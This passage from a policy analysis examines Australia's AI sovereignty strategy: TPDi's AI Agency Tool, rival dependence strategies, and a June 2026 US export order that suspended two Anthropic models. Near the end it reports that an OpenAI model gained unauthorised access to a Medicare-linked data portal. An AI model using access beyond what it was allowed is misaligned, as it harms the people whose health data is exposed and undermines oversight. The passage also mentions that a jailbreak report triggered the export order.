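TPDi then compared its ratings with the government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025. It found that every significant commitment in the plan was in an area where the evidence supported building, using or maintaining an advantage. Those areas include data centres, public cloud services, general AI applications, adoption by government and small business, and international engagement.

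However, the plan makes significant commitments on only two of the eight capabilities with very high agency, geospatial data and international influence. TPDi wants the government to turn next to the other six: minerals, computer vision, and medical, environmental, demographic and infrastructure data.

It also found gaps in areas where Australia is not especially strong. It would prioritise computing power for the public sector and public-interest work, inclusive and discerning adoption of AI, models that reflect Australia's cultures, and regulatory oversight. The government has a different view of what oversight is needed. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, says that existing laws will remain the foundation and that each regulator will deal with AI in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI systems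 and advise ministers and regulators. That should help regulators understand the technology, but it does less to address harms that fall between two regulators' responsibilities or that neither has the power to stop.

TPDi considers some of the plan's omissions sensible, such as its limited coverage of making AI chips and building frontier models, because Australia has a low competitive advantage in both. It observes that the plan's "strategic silences" line up with areas of low agency.

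Low competitive advantage is a good reason not to expect profits from an industry, but governments sometimes pay for things they are bad at because they fear being cut off. Hawkins' favourite comparison illustrates that risk. She says Australia should use its strengths to bargain in AI, as the prime minister did when he used the country's gas reserves to secure diesel. Australia had to bargain for diesel because it imports most of what it uses. A measure of competitive advantage cannot settle whether a domestic AI model would be worth its cost as insurance.

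The close match between the plan and the evidence is also only weak confirmation of either, because the two documents may rely on some of the same evidence. MLex reported in September 2025 that the findings of TPDi's consultation were likely to inform the plan, and the federal industry department, which published the plan, is one of TPDi's founding contributors. The comparison could still be right, and TPDi did criticise the plan's neglect of six major strengths.

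### How much rests on judgement?

Early coverage did little to test the ratings. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Spatial Source and Salivio all published the same quotations from Weaver and Hawkins. The most useful list of possible objections came from TPDi itself, which asked the public in November 2025 whether it had rated any capability too high or too low, whether it had judged global scarcity correctly, and whether its scoring systems measured what they were supposed to.

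Those were the right questions, because TPDi had little or no evidence for several capabilities in the draft. Experts can often fill such gaps with their judgement, and often should, but a rating based on opinion deserves less confidence than one based on data. Consulting 250 people reduces the risk that one eccentric view decides a score, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. People who work in Australian AI have some reason to think well of it, and ACS, a funder, also took part in the expert review.

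International influence is the clearest case. Geospatial data can be counted and compared to some extent, but influence has no agreed unit. It is also the field where TPDi's executive director made her career. Australia's record at the UN is mixed, since it succeeded on humanitarian law in 2021 but could not repeat that success in 2025. Stanford's index offers some outside support for the "very high" rating, because Australia performs better there on policy and governance than on commercial measures, but the rating may still be generous.

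The final version of TPDi's tool covers 103 capabilities, up from 101 in the draft. The draft had an "agency spectrum" with separate scores for power and opportunity. In the final version, TPDi combines a rating on a "sovereignty spectrum" with ratings for maturity and scarcity to produce a single agency score. One score is easier to explain to a minister, but it makes TPDi's method of combining the ratings more important.

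Two countries with the same average score can face very different risks. Suppose assessors scored each of the four sovereignty elements out of five and took the average. Country A rents an excellent foreign model and has nothing of its own. It gets 5 for access, 1 for control, 2 for choice and 1 for leverage, an average of 2.25. Country B has a mediocre model of its own and poor access to foreign ones. It gets 2 for access, 2 for control, 3 for choice and 2 for leverage, which also averages 2.25. If foreign suppliers then cut off both countries and access falls to 1, A's average drops to 1.25 and B's only to 2. Assessors should therefore read the four elements separately, which the tool allows, rather than rely on the average.

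Something close to this happened in June 2026, the month the report came out. As Brookings recounts, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Any Australian business that relied on them lost all access, though nothing about Australia had changed. TPDi discussed the case in a Tech Mirror episode called "AI Agency & Mythos 5", presenting the tool as a way to bring nuance to the debate about dependence. The tool can do that, since assessors who had rated choice honestly would have seen the exposure. But assessors in 2025 could not have predicted the directive's date, and access ratings will need updating more often than ratings for mineral deposits. TPDi designed the method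 to be repeatable and plans a digital version.

Researchers at Cambridge have since published a broader comparison, *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026). It divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and compares countries' positions in it with what their policies mention. It uses 117 policy documents and covers 47 countries and territories, as well as the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Governments tended to write about finished products, such as large language models, and to leave out the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them. In some countries, what the government held and what its policy named were "two different lists". TPDi's complaint that the Australian plan neglects minerals fits this pattern.

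Liu and Turobov also distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work takes place, since "Australian" could describe either. Swiss companies have nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection gives a government control by itself. This matters for TPDi's hope that Australia could become a regional hub for data centres. If American companies own the buildings and the chips inside them, the Australian government can tax and regulate the sites, but the US government may also have a say in how the owners use them.

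### Could minerals buy access to chips?

TPDi's practical advice depends on using strengths to offset weaknesses, and Hawkins' leading example is trading minerals for chips. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* also counts critical minerals among the assets that would give Australia "cooperative leverage" in negotiating access to American AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* starts from the premise that middle powers are becoming crucial suppliers to the global AI industry as well as customers.

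China has bargaining power over rare earths because it dominates the supply chain, including the refining that turns ore into material manufacturers can use. Australia has ore, but until it or its partners refine much more of it, an Australian threat to withhold supplies would worry buyers less than a Chinese one, and carrying it out would hurt Australian miners too. Private companies own most of those mines and have contracts to honour.

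The goods on each side of the bargain also differ. Many countries refine diesel, so a gas exporter can look for a willing seller. Only a few companies supply the most advanced AI chips, and they need Washington's permission to export them. Chipmakers also may not need the minerals that Australia has most of, since lithium goes mainly into batteries and rare earths into magnets. Those minerals matter a great deal to the US government, which worries about car factories and weapons, but less to the companies that allocate the chips, so any deal would probably have to be between governments.

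Australia was already working with the US on critical minerals through Pax Silica when the June directive cut off Anthropic's models, and its membership brought no exemption. This shows that goodwill over minerals is not enough. It doesn't prove that trading minerals for AI access would fail, since the directive covered all foreign nationals and Australia had not negotiated guaranteed access in return for its minerals. To secure that access, Australia would have to name the chips or models it wants and write into the agreement what happens if Washington later withholds them.

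Five of the eight strengths are kinds of data, which may benefit Australians at home more than the other three but help Australia least in a negotiation. Hawkins would use the data to improve emergency management and health care for Australians. That may be the best use for it, but it gives Australia no leverage over a foreign supplier. To gain leverage, Australia would have to offer outsiders something they want, such as access to medical records for training models. Patients might object, and a government cannot easily take back data that a company has already used for training.

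## Rival strategies for a country that depends on foreign AI

Trading minerals for access to AI is only one way to handle dependence. Razavi, a co-author of TPDi's AI Agency Tool, says the tool helps governments decide "where to build, where to partner, and where to hedge". Others would choose a different mix from Weaver's. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would concentrate on the partnership with the United States, while a group of Australian technology companies would rather build. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer AI development abroad and instead prepare for its effects at home.

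### Depend on America, but negotiate the terms

In her August 2026 report on "managed dependence" for the United States Studies Centre, Merchant starts from how few countries make advanced AI. In 2024 the US and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, and the rest of the world released 13. Security concerns rule out Chinese models for Australia's most important uses, so in her view Australia will depend on the US whatever it decides, but it can still influence the terms of that dependence.

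She wants Washington and the American companies to let Australians use the most capable models without restrictions that Americans don't face. She also wants the companies to run those models reliably on hardware inside Australia for sensitive work. The data centres already in Australia don't guarantee this, because American companies control most of their chips. Amazon's cloud business will run the government's A$2 billion top-secret computing platform, due in 2027, and Australia has no alternative at that level of classification.

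Merchant would negotiate with three parties:

- **The US government.** Australia and the US agreed in October 2025 to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal. She wants it to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. There is a precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the US, under which Washington made Australia eligible for licence-free defence trade.
- **The AI companies.** Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety work, economic data and infrastructure forecasts. She would seek stronger agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on prompt releases and fair prices.
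- **The cloud companies.** Australia controls land, energy and planning approvals, and could offer good conditions in return for guaranteed computing capacity.

Weaver would agree with much of this, since she too rejects the idea that a country must be either self-sufficient or helpless. But Merchant's plan relies on one government, and Weaver wants more partners partly because she doubts that government.

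### Build it in Australia

In October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that Australia must build its own AI from the ground up, and not rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They also wanted the government to buy from Australian companies, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

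The attraction is control, because Washington can't use a letter to an American company to switch off a model that Australians trained and run themselves. Government contracts would also give local developers the steady customers they need to grow.

Merchant thinks building a home-grown model doesn't make financial sense. The most detailed Australian proposal she found would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", while by one estimate, developing frontier models costs around US$500 billion. France and Canada have invested heavily in their national champions, Mistral and Cohere, but both companies are falling further behind. She argues that importing foreign models is cheaper when they are available, and that a home-grown model would be too far behind to replace them when they aren't.

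The last step does not always follow. A bank under attack from criminals with the best available model may well need an equally good one, but a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient notes has no such opponent, and an older model would keep the service running.

But that hospital could do without an Australian model by downloading an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. Merchant is right that these models trail the frontier and that developers may stop releasing them, but a copy already on the hospital's servers would keep working. This makes a better case for Australian-owned computers than for training an Australian frontier model, and even those computers would need American-designed chips. TPDi's priorities are close to this position, since they include public computing power but not frontier models.

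### Look after your own country first

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht addresses campaigners who want middle powers to make American and Chinese AI development safer. He thinks middle powers can't exert that influence and lose credibility by trying. Much of his argument also applies to Weaver. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects that any developer that finds a rule too burdensome will enlist the US administration against it. He thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

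He says this worked better in the past because few leaders were paying attention. Europe's data-protection law spread abroad while mid-level officials handled such matters. Now leaders everywhere care about AI, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies, so a middle power can't count on being ignored again.

Leicht would spend the effort on national defences. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare for AI misuse. Those countries could also suffer more from job losses. If AI companies replace American workers, the US government can tax the companies and redistribute the money, but if they replace workers in a middle power, much of the income would go to the United States. He also worries that an uneven spread of AI could set off dormant conflicts.

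Weaver shares some of these priorities. She complained in 2023 that existential risk was crowding out attention to the AI people already used, and Leicht also wants middle powers to concentrate on how AI affects their own citizens. He allows that a middle power in a position of strength might one day influence AI development. But he would build national strength before trying to shape anyone else's conduct, while Weaver fears that other countries will have written the rules by then.

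### Can Australia count on American models?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order cited national security and applied to foreigners inside the US as well as abroad (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Americans lost access too. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, joked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had written it without Fable 5's help because he had no choice.

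Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, he wrote that certain "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, and that the listed organisations and their foreign employees would no longer need a licence. Both models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported.

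Merchant concludes that the US has "the legal standing and the political will" to restrict foreign access. The political will is plain, but the legal standing is less certain. Lawfare found it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review called the existing regulations a "strained fit". In May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the trained parameters. These legal doubts would not have helped a customer in Sydney, because Anthropic disabled the models anyway. The Tech Policy Design Institute's tool, the subject of Weaver's podcast episode on the case, can help a government find this kind of vulnerability, but the government still has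 to arrange a replacement.

The June case also shows a gap in Merchant's plan. She wants Australians to have the same access as Americans, but in this case almost nobody in either country had access for two weeks. An exemption for Australia wouldn't have helped either, since Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were Australian. An approach based on Lutnick's list seems more practical. Australia could ask Washington to approve named hospitals, banks and government agencies in advance, so that a company would know whom it could keep serving.

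Those who want to build at home are right that the June order showed the risk was real, but it didn't show that the risk justifies a domestic frontier model. The order covered two models from one company for less than three weeks, and many customers could have switched to another supplier. A longer ban on every leading American model would be a much stronger argument for building one.

The administration reportedly finalised a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Publishing it would answer that, but it wouldn't show how Washington behaves in an emergency. The real test will come if the US restricts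 another model after Australia has signed an access agreement. Merchant's approach will have worked if Australian customers keep their service while other foreigners lose it, but a domestic fallback will look much more sensible if Australians lose it too.

### What can Australia's strengths buy?

Merchant says an asset provides leverage only if the AI supply chain can't function without it, the US can't design around it, and few other countries can supply it. She argues that Australia doesn't need to threaten to withhold anything, because its value to Washington rests on trust. She calls this "cooperative leverage".

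Australia doesn't yet meet her conditions. China controls about 90% of rare-earth processing and 98% of gallium production. Of the minerals she examined, only neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in magnets, would give Australia a strong enough position, based on projected supply. Gallium, which chipmakers use, could also do so if Australia expands its program to a second refinery, at Pinjarra in Western Australia.

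Another possibility is to host the data centres where American companies train frontier models, which Merchant thinks could make Australia indispensable. It is far from indispensable now, since American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$16.5 billion in Australia, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. But companies training frontier models need electricity quickly, and a new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Australia has land and sunshine, and the US government already trusts it with sensitive intelligence facilities.

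Merchant's last candidate is the testing of AI for national security risks. Australia's AI Safety Institute will have only A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for its British counterpart. She therefore proposes that it specialise in threats it can assess with intelligence from the Five Eyes, the alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US.

This assessment is less flattering than TPDi's, partly because TPDi's tool measures competitive advantage, while Merchant asks what Washington would miss.

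But even an asset that Washington would miss may not secure access to a model. The US could withhold the model and keep buying Australian magnet metals, and Merchant's plan rules out withholding the metals in return. She relies on the political consequences of treating a valued ally badly to deter the US, but Britain's experience suggests that those consequences can be minor. Britain is also a Five Eyes member and an AUKUS partner, yet she reports that the terms of its Technology Prosperity Deal let Washington suspend the deal over unrelated trade disputes. She sensibly wants a clause making Australia's deal stand alone, but a US government willing to break the deal could ignore that clause too.

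Leicht accepts that countries with important positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal". Others may not believe a threat to use it, because carrying it out would do so much damage to the country that made it. Weaver's idea of spreading that damage across a coalition would help only if the other members agreed to accept their share.

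Comparing Australia's technology deal with the US to those of Britain, Japan and South Korea would be a fairly good test of whether its assets give it bargaining power. According to Merchant, the US used a standard template for the other three. If Australia's version guarantees access to models and the others don't, its minerals, land or security ties probably helped it win that guarantee. If Australia gets the template, it doesn't yet have the bargaining power that both Merchant and TPDi hope to build.

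### Can middle powers manage without a great power?

The best data on this comes from a Quincy Institute brief, which calls cooperation that leaves out both the US and China "workarounding". Its dataset covers 24 middle powers with substantial technological capabilities and 32 partner countries, and records 186 cases between 2020 and July 2025. Just over half crossed from one sector to another, such as from digital trade into energy or health, and 42% involved at least three sectors.

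The researchers found the agreements through targeted internet searches between May and July 2025. This probably makes recent growth look somewhat steeper than it was, because a memorandum from 2023 is easier to find online than one from 1995. They included only agreements involving at least two of the 24 countries, and they left out deals between one of those countries and the European Union. A vague promise to cooperate and a plan to build weapons together each count as one case. The dataset records how formal each agreement is, but even a formal agreement can fail to produce results.

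The dataset also can't include what may be Australia's best recent example, an interim agreement on electronic commerce that Australia, Japan and Singapore led at the World Trade Organization in March 2026. Seventeen of the 24 middle powers signed, but so did China, whose signature alone disqualifies the agreement under the dataset's definition. The US took part in the negotiations but didn't sign. For Weaver's purposes, the agreement is more encouraging than many that qualify, because middle powers led the work and a great power joined them.

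Leicht would expect the difficulty to start when a great power objects. Discussing a proposal from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to force limits on American AI development by threatening critical digital infrastructure, he points out that any participating country would gain a great deal by deserting the others. Weaver's suggestions are less extreme, but a country in her coalition would face a milder version of the same temptation if Washington offered it a better trade deal to leave.

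The Quincy Institute says middle powers cannot escape American or Chinese power but can make their dependence less one-sided. This is close to what Weaver's institute means by agency, and an agreement can achieve it without any change in US policy.

More ambitiously, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). The US and China both belong to the G20, so the code would need at least their tolerance to have any authority. Yet Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, does not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Britain hasn't legislated at home, so it can't yet offer Australia the compatible laws that Weaver's coalition requires.

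To settle the argument between Weaver and Leicht, researchers would need to find agreements that Washington or Beijing actively opposed and check whether the members still carried them out a few years later. More signatures would not settle it. Weaver's coalition would look realistic if most of these agreements held, but Leicht would be right to put national preparation first if members usually left when a great power offered them something better.

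### What Canberra has done since July

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised laws to govern data centres' use of power and water and to protect creative copyright (The Jakarta Post, *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI*, 2026). He also announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI (Gupta, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, 2026). The framework also covered education and the workforce, and someone in his own Labor Party called it "doomed to failure", according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026).

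A security breach then pushed the government further. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Albanese announced the same day that a new regulator would enforce mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. Those that don't comply will face significant penalties.

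This differs greatly from the National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws. There is no evidence that Weaver influenced the decision. Albanese said the task was to ensure "that we shape AI rather than AI shape us", which resembles TPDi's definition of agency as a country's power to shape its AI future, but politicians often talk about shaping technology, and the Medicare breach is enough to explain the new regulator.

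Leicht's argument suggests that the plan's prompt reports of breaches will fare better than its security controls during development. The reports would help Australia defend itself, which is the kind of work he recommends, while the controls would regulate what American companies do inside the United States. Still, the government is responding to an intrusion into an Australian health system, so voters are unlikely to see the law as a sacrifice for the rest of the world.

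The plan also complicates Merchant's strategy. She would use the Australian Standards to require American companies to promise computing capacity in return for permission to build data centres. Australia would then be asking the same companies for early access to their best models while threatening them with penalties, and the companies could complain to Washington during the technology negotiations.

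Weaver warned in 2023 that AI companies would leave if Australia regulated them dramatically on its own. Australia's new standards will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). If Parliament passes them before other countries adopt similar rules, the companies' response will test her warning.
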